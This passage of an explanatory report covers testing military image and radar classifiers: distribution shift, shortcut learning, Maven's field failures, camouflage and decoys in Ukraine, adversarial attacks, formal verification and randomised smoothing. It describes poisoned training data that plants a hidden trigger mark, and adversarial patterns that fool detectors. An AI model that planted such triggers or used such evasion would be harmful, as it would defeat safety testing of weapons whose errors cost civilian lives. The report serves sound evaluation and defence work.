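Suppose a classifier correctly labels 92 per cent of desert images and 40 per cent of snow images. On a test set with 80 per cent desert images and 20 per cent snow images, it scores 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 40, or 81.6 per cent. If an army then uses it where those proportions are reversed, it scores 0.2 × 92 + 0.8 × 40, or 50.4 per cent. A buyer who knows only the test score can't work out the score in the field, because a classifier that scored 81.6 per cent on both kinds of image would have had the same test result.

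With separate results for each condition, anyone can calculate the expected accuracy for a new mix. This is called reweighting:

expected accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

Here *a* is the accuracy in each condition and *w* is that condition's share of the images encountered in use. In the example, each snow image counts four times as much as it did in the test (0.8 / 0.2), and each desert image counts a quarter as much.

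Reweighting makes the result less certain when it gives a lot of weight to a small part of the test. If the test has 1,000 independent images and 200 of them show snow, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the original average and about 5 for the reweighted average. If only 20 images show snow, the margin for the reweighted average is about 17 points.

Weighting the accuracy in each condition by its expected share of use cannot give a single overall figure if testers never sampled one of the conditions. Suppose 20 per cent of the images in use will show desert, 50 per cent snow and 30 per cent forest, and the test included no forest. Desert and snow contribute 38.4 points to the expected accuracy, and forest could contribute anything from 0 to 30. The overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 38.4 to 68.4 per cent, and only tests in forest can narrow that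 range.

A less obvious failure occurs when a condition is too broad. If every snow image in the test shows fresh snow under a blue sky, the 40 per cent figure may not apply to slush at dusk. Reweighting also can't correct for a change in meaning, because the accuracies were then measured against wrong labels.

### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

A classifier may fail in a new place because it never learned to recognise the object. Training fits a model to whatever distinguishes one label from another in the training data, and that may be the background. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the launcher classifier that responds to camouflage netting would be an example.

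Some of the best evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines the echoes of radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite into an image and works at night and in any weather. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested SAR classifiers mainly on MSTAR, a public American collection of images of ten types of vehicle. They distinguish "standard operating conditions", in which test images closely resemble training images, from "extended operating conditions", in which something important changes. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) lists such changes, including the radar's viewing angle, the position of movable parts, partial concealment and differences between vehicles of the same type.

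In the standard test, the radar points down at the vehicles at 17 degrees below the horizontal in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images. Deep networks now score about 99 per cent on this test, but it is easy because the angles differ by only two degrees. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes extended tests at 30 and 45 degrees.

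Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested whether a network could identify vehicles from the background alone. Setting the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image to zero removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still identified the correct vehicle type 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground must therefore differ between vehicle types, and in the same way in the training and test images.

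This result shows that a shortcut is available, but not that ordinary networks take it, because Shaya trained a separate network on the frames. An earlier experiment that Shaya cites is stronger evidence that they do. Removing the background from the images given to an already trained classifier cut its accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as much as masking the vehicle, which cut it to 27 per cent. Part of both drops may come from the masking, since a partly blank image is unfamiliar to the classifier. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains that researchers could overlook such reliance because, in MSTAR, the background that helps a classifier in training also helps it in the test.

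*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer collection of radar images, taken from a drone, of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, so networks can be tested on backgrounds that differ from those in their training data. Shaya trained networks on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on images from the city, factory and woodland scenes.

| What the network saw | Accuracy on new images from the training scenes | Accuracy in unfamiliar scenes |
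|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing most of the background raised accuracy in unfamiliar scenes by 8 points, so the background was causing some of the errors. But it accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy, because the network that saw just the vehicle and the ground next to it still lost 64 points. Liu and colleagues note that buildings and trees can hide a vehicle or mix their echoes with the vehicle's. Engineers who remove a shortcut like this still have to test the classifier in the new place.

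### Whether a familiar score predicts an unfamiliar one

If accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy elsewhere, testing in every new place would be less urgent. Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers in standard conditions and then with one condition changed at a time, so their results can be used to check this. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier after each change. The last column gives the rank correlation between the standard scores and the new ones, calculated from their published results. It is 1 if the ten classifiers stay in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

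| Change between training and test | Best accuracy | Rank correlation with standard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard conditions) | 96.4% | – |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 0.92 |
| Polarisation, the orientation of the radio waves | 84.6% | 0.85 |
| Looking down at 30 to 60 degrees instead of 15 | 43.1% | 0.92 |
| Scene | 33.6% | 0.10 |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% | −0.24 |

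The standard test score predicted well which classifier would do best with a new frequency or a steeper viewing angle, but it was almost useless for a new scene or a new side of the vehicle. The classifier that came last in the standard test came first when the radar imaged the vehicles from new sides. Ten classifiers are too few for the exact correlations to mean much, but the difference between the first two conditions and the last two is large.

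Accuracy can fall in new conditions even when the ranking of classifiers stays the same. The best classifier at steeper angles scored 43 per cent there, down from 96 per cent in standard conditions. Classifiers with similar standard scores can also perform differently in other conditions. Shaya compared two networks that scored 90.8 and 91.3 per cent in standard conditions but 22.8 and 16.8 per cent in unfamiliar scenes. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order for the same two designs in those scenes, so the details of training matter too. A buyer can use standard scores to choose a classifier for an unfamiliar condition only if earlier tests show that classifiers with higher standard scores also tend to score higher after that kind of change.

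Accuracy also depends on how much the test conditions differ from the training conditions. In another experiment, Shaya gave each network 230 images of every vehicle type and varied only the radar's downward viewing angles. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, accuracy averaged 57 per cent. It fell to 39 per cent at a gap of 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over two or three training angles did not help.

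More data might help, but perhaps only when the test angle is close to the training angle. Liu and colleagues trained one of the same network designs on nearly three times as many images, all taken at 15 degrees. It scored 63 per cent at 30 degrees, against 55 for Shaya's network, and 21 per cent at 60 degrees, against 22. The training methods also differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

A network can do worse on vehicle types it has not seen from a given angle if its training data show other types from that angle. Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types only at 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, the networks recognised those ten types 9.0 per cent of the time and labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of them as one of the 30. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, networks recognised the ten types 22.4 per cent of the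 time. If an army had many images of enemy launchers from above but few of local lorries, the equivalent error would be labelling a lorry as a launcher. The network's good performance on launchers would make this error harder to notice.

### Maven outside the desert

There is much less public evidence about military systems in use. The best-known figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Military Times' account of it, Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its figure fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. Manson dates a visit to the corps to about 2023, so the tests are probably from that year or earlier.

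Neither account gives false alarm rates or establishes that the analysts and the software had the same images and the same amount of time. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson said that Maven's developers struggled to measure accuracy, partly because they had no human baseline. They also argued that comparing the software with people was unfair, because algorithms could search far more territory. That is a reasonable argument for using the software to suggest places to look, as in Somalia, where, according to Manson, an early algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. But that argument doesn't show that anyone should rely on the software's labels.

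According to Manson's 2026 interviews, algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green, and scores in Ukraine fell to between 10 and 30 per cent after Russia invaded in February 2022. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow, and they couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off.

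In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that the Americans collected new satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms, partly on images of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The scores then began to recover. A model trained on that line could learn to look for a queue of vehicles on a road, so a fair test of the improvement would need images of tanks in fields, villages and woods.

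Manson gave the Ukrainian figures in 2026, but they describe algorithms from 2022 that contractors have since retrained. More recent evidence is mixed. In 2025 Maven's developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea is lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous collection of images.

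According to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven, drew a different lesson from such problems. He argued that putting AI on the battlefield before it was ready was the only way to improve it and to teach a new generation of fighters to use it. War does supply data that peacetime testing lacks, such as images of wrecked Russian tanks in Ukrainian snow. But an army can test an algorithm on those images and retrain it before anyone uses its results to carry out a strike.

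In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a worse failure, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The Air Force first gave an experimental model data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly above. After the switch, the model was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson attributed the failure to the training data.

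The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, which is more than the "subtle tweak" Defense One describes, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. It does show that a model's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls sharply, so testers can't use confidence as a substitute for labelled images from the new conditions.

### Building the test

Testers can turn the written operating conditions into a matrix, with one cell for each combination that matters. They should change one condition at a time where they can, which would have made the Air Force's result easier to interpret. The invented matrix below shows how many vehicles a classifier labelled correctly.

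| Terrain | Clear | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 184 of 200 (92%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | Not claimed |
| Farmland | 180 of 200 (90%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Forest | 35 of 50 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | No trials |

The classifier is right 85 per cent of the time overall, but only 40 per cent of the time on snow-covered farmland. Reporting only the overall figure would hide this difference. The farmland score comes from only 20 trials, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 64 per cent, so testers should report the interval along with the score. There is no result for snow-covered forest. The maker should either test the classifier there or remove that condition from the claim, since scores from neighbouring cells can't replace a test.

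The lowest score in a large matrix of test conditions is partly due to chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90 per cent in each of 20 cells, and each cell has 50 trials, the worst cell will score about 81 per cent on average. Testers who find a weak cell should run more trials there before concluding that its conditions are unusually difficult.

A bad cell can also pass its test by chance. A detector that wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles in a cell has a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 trials there without an error. If the detector is that bad in all 20 cells and testers approve each cell separately, one cell will pass on average. To keep the chance that any bad cell passes to 5 per cent, testers need 597 error-free trials in each cell. If they approve the detector only when every cell passes, 299 error-free trials per cell are enough.

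Engineers also have to keep some whole places and seasons out of the training data. If they split a collection at random, images of the same lorry from nearly the same angle can end up in both the training and test sets. Shaya warns about this for radar images, and Liu and colleagues' standard test divided its images at random, so its 96.4 per cent result may be too high even for familiar conditions. With images from five places, engineers can train a model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until they have tested on each place. For seasons, they can train on images from spring to autumn and test on winter.

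For predicting how a model will do in a new place, thousands of images from five places amount to a sample of only five. If the model passes in all five, it has a six-in-seven chance of passing in a sixth, by Littlewood and Strigini's rule for development methods. This assumes that the sixth place comes from the same range as the others, which an army can't count on when the enemy can influence where the fighting happens.

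If engineers keep adjusting a model until it does well in a place held out of its training data, they gradually fit the model to that place, which can make it a less reliable test of how the model will do elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on data from many environments but checked only in temperate parts of Europe. The weapon may then do badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them. An independent tester should keep images from at least one place and one season secret until the final test.

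To find shortcuts, Shaya recommends that researchers report accuracy with the vehicle removed and with the background removed, which takes two extra training runs. An army that buys a finished model may be unable to retrain it, but its testers can film a site with a launcher present and again after it has left. If the model still marks the empty site, it is responding to something other than the launcher. The testers can also park a civilian lorry under the netting that covered the launcher and check whether the model marks the lorry as a launcher.

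Some conditions are too rare, dangerous or expensive to stage, and an army may have few photographs of an enemy's newest missiles. Engineers can simulate the missing images, but Liu and colleagues note that simulated radar images differ from real ones in background clutter, in how vehicles scatter radio waves and in speckle, the grainy noise typical of SAR. Engineers often simulate concealment by setting part of the image to zero, but the result looks nothing like a vehicle half hidden by a building.

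Testers can measure this gap by simulating scenes for which they also have real images, with the same vehicles, angles and weather. SAMPLE, a public collection based on some of the MSTAR vehicles, contains such pairs. Suppose a classifier scores 88 per cent on simulated farmland and 86 per cent on real farmland, but 84 per cent on simulated snow and 45 per cent on real snow. The simulator may be good enough to compare viewing angles over farmland, but it can't support a claim about how the classifier performs in snow. Testers should also check whether the classifier gets the same vehicles wrong in both sets, since similar averages can come from different mistakes.

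Simulation is more trustworthy for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a classifier misses a simulated launcher under pine trees, testers can park a real launcher under real pines and check whether the classifier misses that too. But if the classifier detects the simulated launcher and nobody has photographed a real one under pines, the simulation is the only evidence that the classifier would detect one in a real forest.

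## Testing against deception, and what formal verification can prove

Testers who know how often a launcher detector fails in each kind of terrain and weather can estimate its performance on a new front by weighting their results by how common each condition is there. This works as long as the mix of conditions doesn't depend on the detector. An enemy who studies the detector will seek out the conditions in which it fails, making its average error rate a poor predictor of the next error.

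Suppose 15 launchers in 16 stand in the open or under ordinary netting, where the detector misses 2 per cent of them. The rest stand under a rarer netting, where it misses 50 per cent. Overall, it misses 5 per cent. Once the crews find this out, they all switch to the rarer netting and the miss rate rises to 50 per cent, although nobody has touched the detector. Reweighting averages the miss rates in the different conditions, *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, but a well-informed enemy can always choose the highest:

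miss rate against a well-informed enemy = max(*m*₁, *m*₂, …)

Random trials estimate a detector's average miss rate and can easily leave out the condition where that rate is highest. If the detector fails on one paint pattern in a million, a test on 299 randomly chosen patterns will almost certainly not include that pattern, but an enemy who finds it can paint it on every vehicle.

Camouflage causes misses by hiding real targets, and decoys cause false alarms by imitating them. An enemy can also alter a real object so that it misleads software but not people, for example by adding an odd pattern to a lorry that any person would still recognise as a lorry.

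An opponent may interfere before testing begins, by getting altered or wrongly labelled images into the training data. The resulting model may behave normally until a particular mark appears in the picture. Ordinary test images won't reveal the problem because they don't contain the mark. Buyers therefore need records of where the images and labels came from, and test images from someone outside the supply chain. An army that retrains its models on pictures from the front has a milder form of this problem, because the enemy controls how enemy vehicles look in those pictures.

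### Paint and decoys in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced many examples of deception but few measurements. In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, where vehicles don't hide. No published count supports his estimate, and it doesn't cover false alarms. But a drone maker has little reason to understate what its products can do, so the estimate is good grounds for doubting any high detection rate measured on vehicles in plain view.

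A few months later, Russian forces began painting lorries with black and white stripes, apparently to confuse the drones that hunt them on roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that the paint makes the lorries unlike the images the classifier learned from. A person can still recognise a striped lorry at once, but engineers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A lorry with a swirling design had already appeared. Neither side has published figures on how well the paint works.

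A classifier retrained to ignore paint may mistake civilian lorries for army ones, because it has lost one of the features that distinguish them, and both use these roads. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that a classifier trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses. After each round of retraining, testers should therefore measure false alarms on civilian vehicles again, as well as misses on newly painted military vehicles.

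Decoys have become cheap. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables* (2026) describes inflatable fighters, tanks and air-defence systems that Russia buys from Chinese manufacturers, some for a few hundred dollars. The manufacturers advertise that some models also imitate the heat and radio signals of the real equipment. If so, adding a thermal camera to a drone does not provide an independent check, because one decoy can fool both it and the ordinary camera. Ukraine uses decoys too. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* notes that the steel company Metinvest had supplied 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023.

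Decoys have attracted strikes. In January 2026 a Russian drone unit destroyed what it later admitted was a mock-up of an F-16 on a Ukrainian airfield, Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* reports. But a pilot watching the video may have chosen the target, so the strike doesn't show that the decoy fooled software. Russian troops have also placed uniformed mannequins at fake firing positions along roads, but UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* acknowledges that there are no reliable data on whether they work. In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now runs a decoy company calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

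Successful decoys lower the share of a detector's flags that are correct. In the earlier example of a district with 100 military and 9,900 civilian vehicles, the detector raised 95 correct flags and 99 false ones. If the enemy adds 300 inflatable vehicles and the detector flags 95 per cent of them too, it raises 285 more false flags, and the share that are correct falls from 49 to 20 per cent. Striking a decoy wastes a missile but doesn't usually kill anyone, so testers should count flagged decoys separately from flagged civilian vehicles.

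### Recognition under attack

Laboratory tests of deception restrict the attacker more than war does. In the most common kind, an attacker may change every pixel value in an image by up to a fixed amount, such as 4/255 of the brightness range, which is usually too little for a person to notice. Researchers call an image an adversarial example if it has been altered in this way to cause an error. The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add such images, correctly labelled, to the training data.

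*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 image classifiers with this kind of defence, published between 2018 and 2024. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the defended classifiers averaged 73 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 47 per cent under attack. The most robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, scored 94 per cent on unaltered images and 75 per cent under an attack that made changes of up to 8/255.

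The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers scored 8.5 points higher on these images than defended classifiers of the same designs. An army would have this lower accuracy on every mission, even when the enemy attempted no deception, so it needs both scores to judge whether the defence is worthwhile.

A classifier's measured accuracy under attack depends on which attack is used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of defended ImageNet classifiers under one standard attack and under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. For 11 of them, accuracy was 2 to 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. One classifier was 2.4 points more accurate than another under the single attack but 0.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack. A developer who reports results for only one attack may therefore overstate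 a classifier's robustness and even make it look better than a more robust competitor.

These scores don't transfer directly to a battlefield. The laboratory attack is unrealistically strong because an enemy can rarely edit the pixel values in a drone's camera. But an enemy also isn't limited to changes of 4/255, and can make far larger ones by painting white stripes on a dark green lorry.

Physical trials are closer to the real problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, filmed people wearing specially patterned clothes. An undefended person detector missed the wearer in 96 per cent of the video frames, and nine defended versions of it each missed the wearer in more than 64 per cent. The exact percentages are uncertain because the videos showed only two people turning in circles, but with failure rates this high, it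 is hard to argue that any of the nine defences would be adequate.

### Attackers who know the defence

Zhang and colleagues also tested one of these defences against two kinds of attacker. The defended detector's score stayed above 60 per cent on a standard measure when the patterns were designed without regard to the defence, but it did no better than an undefended detector against the strongest pattern designed with knowledge of the defence. Evaluators who tested only against the first kind of attacker would have missed this failure.

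An army can't count on keeping its model's defences secret, because drones crash and the enemy can study the wreckage, much as investigators studied the computer from the Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Testers should therefore give their attackers a copy of the model and a full description of its defences. The attackers should be able to use anything a real enemy could afford, such as paint, nets or plywood, and to try again after seeing the results. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes a cycle in which training on examples of an attack makes a detector more secure against that attack, and attackers then design a new one against the improved detector. Each change to the model can alter how it responds to attacks, so results from before the last change are weak evidence about the current model.

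Attackers who succeed have found a weakness, but if they fail, the testers know only that these people failed in the time they had. The testers can't use the 299-trial formula to get an error rate from 299 failed attacks, because the attacks aren't a random sample of what the enemy will try. A proof could do better, because it would cover every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has thought of.

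### Proving that an answer can't change

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which means that no change smaller than a set size alters the answer for a given image. If *x* is the list of numbers in the image and *ε* is the largest change allowed to each number, the property is

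label(*x*′) = label(*x*) for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for all *i*

Consider a tiny classifier with two inputs that marks a target whenever its score is above zero:

score = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.5

The operation max(0, …) replaces negative numbers with zero. Many neural networks consist largely of weighted sums followed by this operation, and each unit that performs it is called a neuron. When *x*₁ is 0.9 and *x*₂ is 0.2, the score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the classifier marks a target.

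Now let each input vary by up to 0.05. Then *x*₁ lies between 0.85 and 0.95, and *x*₂ between 0.15 and 0.25, so their difference lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The score lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so it never reaches zero. This proves the property for every input in these ranges, and there are infinitely many, so trials could not check them all.

If each input may vary by 0.15, the difference lies between 0.4 and 1.0 and the score between −0.1 and 0.5. The score does become negative for some inputs. For example, when *x*₁ is 0.75 and *x*₂ is 0.35, it is 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1. This counterexample disproves the property. The property holds for any variation below 0.1, where the lowest score reaches zero.

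### When the bounds are too loose

This method, called interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value at each step. It can fail to prove a true property, because it ignores the connections between the values. Take a classifier with one input, *x*, that can be anything from −1 to 1:

score = 1.5 − max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*)

Each of the two max terms can be as high as 1, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 for the score. But a score of −0.5 would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time, so the method has produced neither a proof nor a real counterexample.

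Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second max term is zero and the first is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the score is always positive.

Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative may need such a split, and *n* of them give up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Verification programs avoid most of this work with branch and bound. They calculate bounds, split only where the bounds are inconclusive, and drop a case once its bounds settle it.

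Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. A program can use a straight line that depends on *x* as an upper bound, instead of a fixed maximum. Between −1 and 1, max(0, *x*) never exceeds (1 + *x*)/2, and max(0, −*x*) never exceeds (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1 because *x* cancels, so the score is at least 0.5, which proves the property without any split. The fastest verifiers combine such linear bounds with branch and bound.

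### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft. One property to verify is, roughly, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first checked such properties in 2017, some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

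The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 questions about them, each within a limit of about two minutes. The programs proved the required property in 139 cases and found a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property, in the other 47, about a quarter. Finding these violations before a network is installed is also useful.

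The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 24 sets, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the questions (3,164), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions concerned very small text classifiers, and the program settled all of those. It settled 91 per cent of the rest. The table shows its results on five of the sets.

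| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

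A question can be settled by disproving the property as well as by proving it. The road-sign classifiers label between 82 and 96 per cent of ordinary German road signs correctly, but the program disproved 36 of their 45 robustness properties and proved none. The size of the network matters less than the table might suggest. VGG16 is by far the largest, but some of its questions allowed a change to only one pixel. The small vision transformers, which use the design behind many modern image models, were much harder to verify for their size.

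For weapons, the main weakness of these results is that they cover only very small changes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier. One CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 84 per cent of unaltered images, and for 66 per cent of all images the verifier also proved that no change of up to 2/255 would alter the correct answer. For a similar classifier and changes of up to 8/255, those figures were 57 and 35 per cent. In another set of problems, about cameras on indoor robots, the program proved 93 of 100 properties, but these allowed the camera to move only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. No proof of this kind covers changes as large as putting zebra stripes on a lorry or hiding it under a net.

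Each proof also covers only one image, and an image of the next launcher will be different. Testers can use sampling to extend the result to new images. If they choose 299 independent images from the stated operating conditions and verify the correct label for every one, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that verification would also succeed for at least 99 per cent of images from those conditions. This partly statistical claim does not hold if the enemy can change the images by more than *ε*.

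Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. The competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one, but eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed program had 94. Vibecheck, which came second and had none, was written mostly by Anthropic's Claude in two months. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. One program reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, compared with the winner's 123. The designers of that set had removed most questions with counterexamples, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed. In the long term, the organisers want to require each verifier to output its proof so that a separate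 program can check it.

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and two chips may round differently. A score barely above zero in the proof could therefore fall below zero on the drone. Engineers can require the proved score to exceed zero by more than the largest possible rounding error, or verify the calculation as the drone's chip performs it, rounding included.

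### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing is a statistical alternative for networks that are too large to verify directly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter presented its best-known form in 2019. The system adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change to the original image has little effect on the result because the noise largely masks it.

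The method measures a change by its total size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, and let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. If *p* is more than one half, no change with a total size below *R* can alter the vote, where

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a share *p* of a normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

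Nobody knows *p* exactly, but the system can estimate it by the same reasoning testers apply to error-free trials. If 299 noisy copies all receive the label "launcher", *p* is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence. The trials are independent, unlike video frames, because the system generates fresh noise for each. With noise of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

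That protection is limited. A change of total size 0.58, spread evenly over the 120,000 numbers in a 200-by-200 colour image, alters each by about 0.0017, which is less than half a step on a 255-step scale. A painted stripe that alters only 1,000 of the numbers by 0.5 each is a change of total size about 16.

Smoothing uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for a network of any size or design. But the guarantee applies only to the vote, so the drone would have to run the classifier hundreds of times for each image. The noise also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. At 95 per cent confidence, up to one in 20 such calculations may overstate *p*, so a weapon's designer would want more copies and a stricter confidence level.

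### Properties that nobody can write down

The most serious objection to relying on proofs here is that nobody has formally defined "combatant" or "surrendering" in terms of pixels. A verifier can only check a property stated mathematically, which for a vision system means a statement about pixels, so even much faster verifiers would not solve this problem.

Local robustness avoids the need for a definition by requiring only that the answer stay the same when the input changes slightly, not that it be right. A classifier that labels every image "launcher" is perfectly robust, and one that labels a school a barracks is robust on that image if no small change alters the label. A robust classifier need not sort things as people do, a point made in the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

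Stability can even be the wrong property to prove. From far away, a white flag may occupy only a few pixels. If a classifier is proven to give the same answer no matter how a few pixels change, it must give the same answer with or without the flag.

One reply is to define the property with an image generator. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, a network generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the chosen distance, so the property is defined in metres instead of pixels. The winning program proved 8 of the 21 properties in this set and found counterexamples to 12. A similar generator could produce images of launchers at various ranges and angles. But it would have to learn from examples what a launcher looks like, so a proof would cover only the launchers it can generate,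 and testers would still have to check those against real ones.

Even a perfect generator would not be enough to prove that a classifier always labels combatants correctly. If a fighter and an armed shop guard look identical to the camera, the classifier must give both the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them.

The better reply is that a weapon has other parts, and engineers can state exactly what some of them must do. A geographic limit is a good example. Suppose a munition may strike only inside a square 20 kilometres on each side. Its estimate of the aim point's position is never wrong by more than 50 metres in either direction, and it never lands more than 100 metres from the aim point in either direction. A short program rejects any aim point whose estimated position is less than 150 metres from an edge. Measured from one edge, the estimated position *a* of every permitted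 aim point then satisfies

150 ≤ *a* ≤ 19,850

The point of impact differs from *a* by at most 150 metres (50 + 100), so it lies between 0 and 20,000 metres from that edge. The same argument applies in the other direction. This proves that the munition lands inside the square whatever the classifier does, even if the enemy has fooled it. Engineers can write similar rules for time limits and for the order of the steps that arm a weapon, and a runtime monitor can enforce these rules during a mission.

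How useful such a proof is depends on what else is in the square. In an area of sea a navy has cleared of other traffic, it removes most of the danger to civilians. In a city, it guarantees only that any mistake will happen inside the square. The proof also assumes that errors stay within the two limits, and an enemy who feeds the munition false satellite navigation signals can push the error past the first. Testers should therefore have their attackers try to deceive the navigation system as well as the camera.

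## Limiting the system while it runs

A munition confined to a set area can still hit the wrong vehicle there. Engineers can lower that risk by letting it strike only when its classifier is probably right, but this requires a way to judge that during the mission, without knowing the correct answer. The obvious measure to use is the classifier's own confidence.

### Checking confidence against accuracy

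A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a confidence of *p*, it is right a share *p* of the time:

P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

To measure this, testers group labelled cases by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows invented results for 1,000 vehicles.

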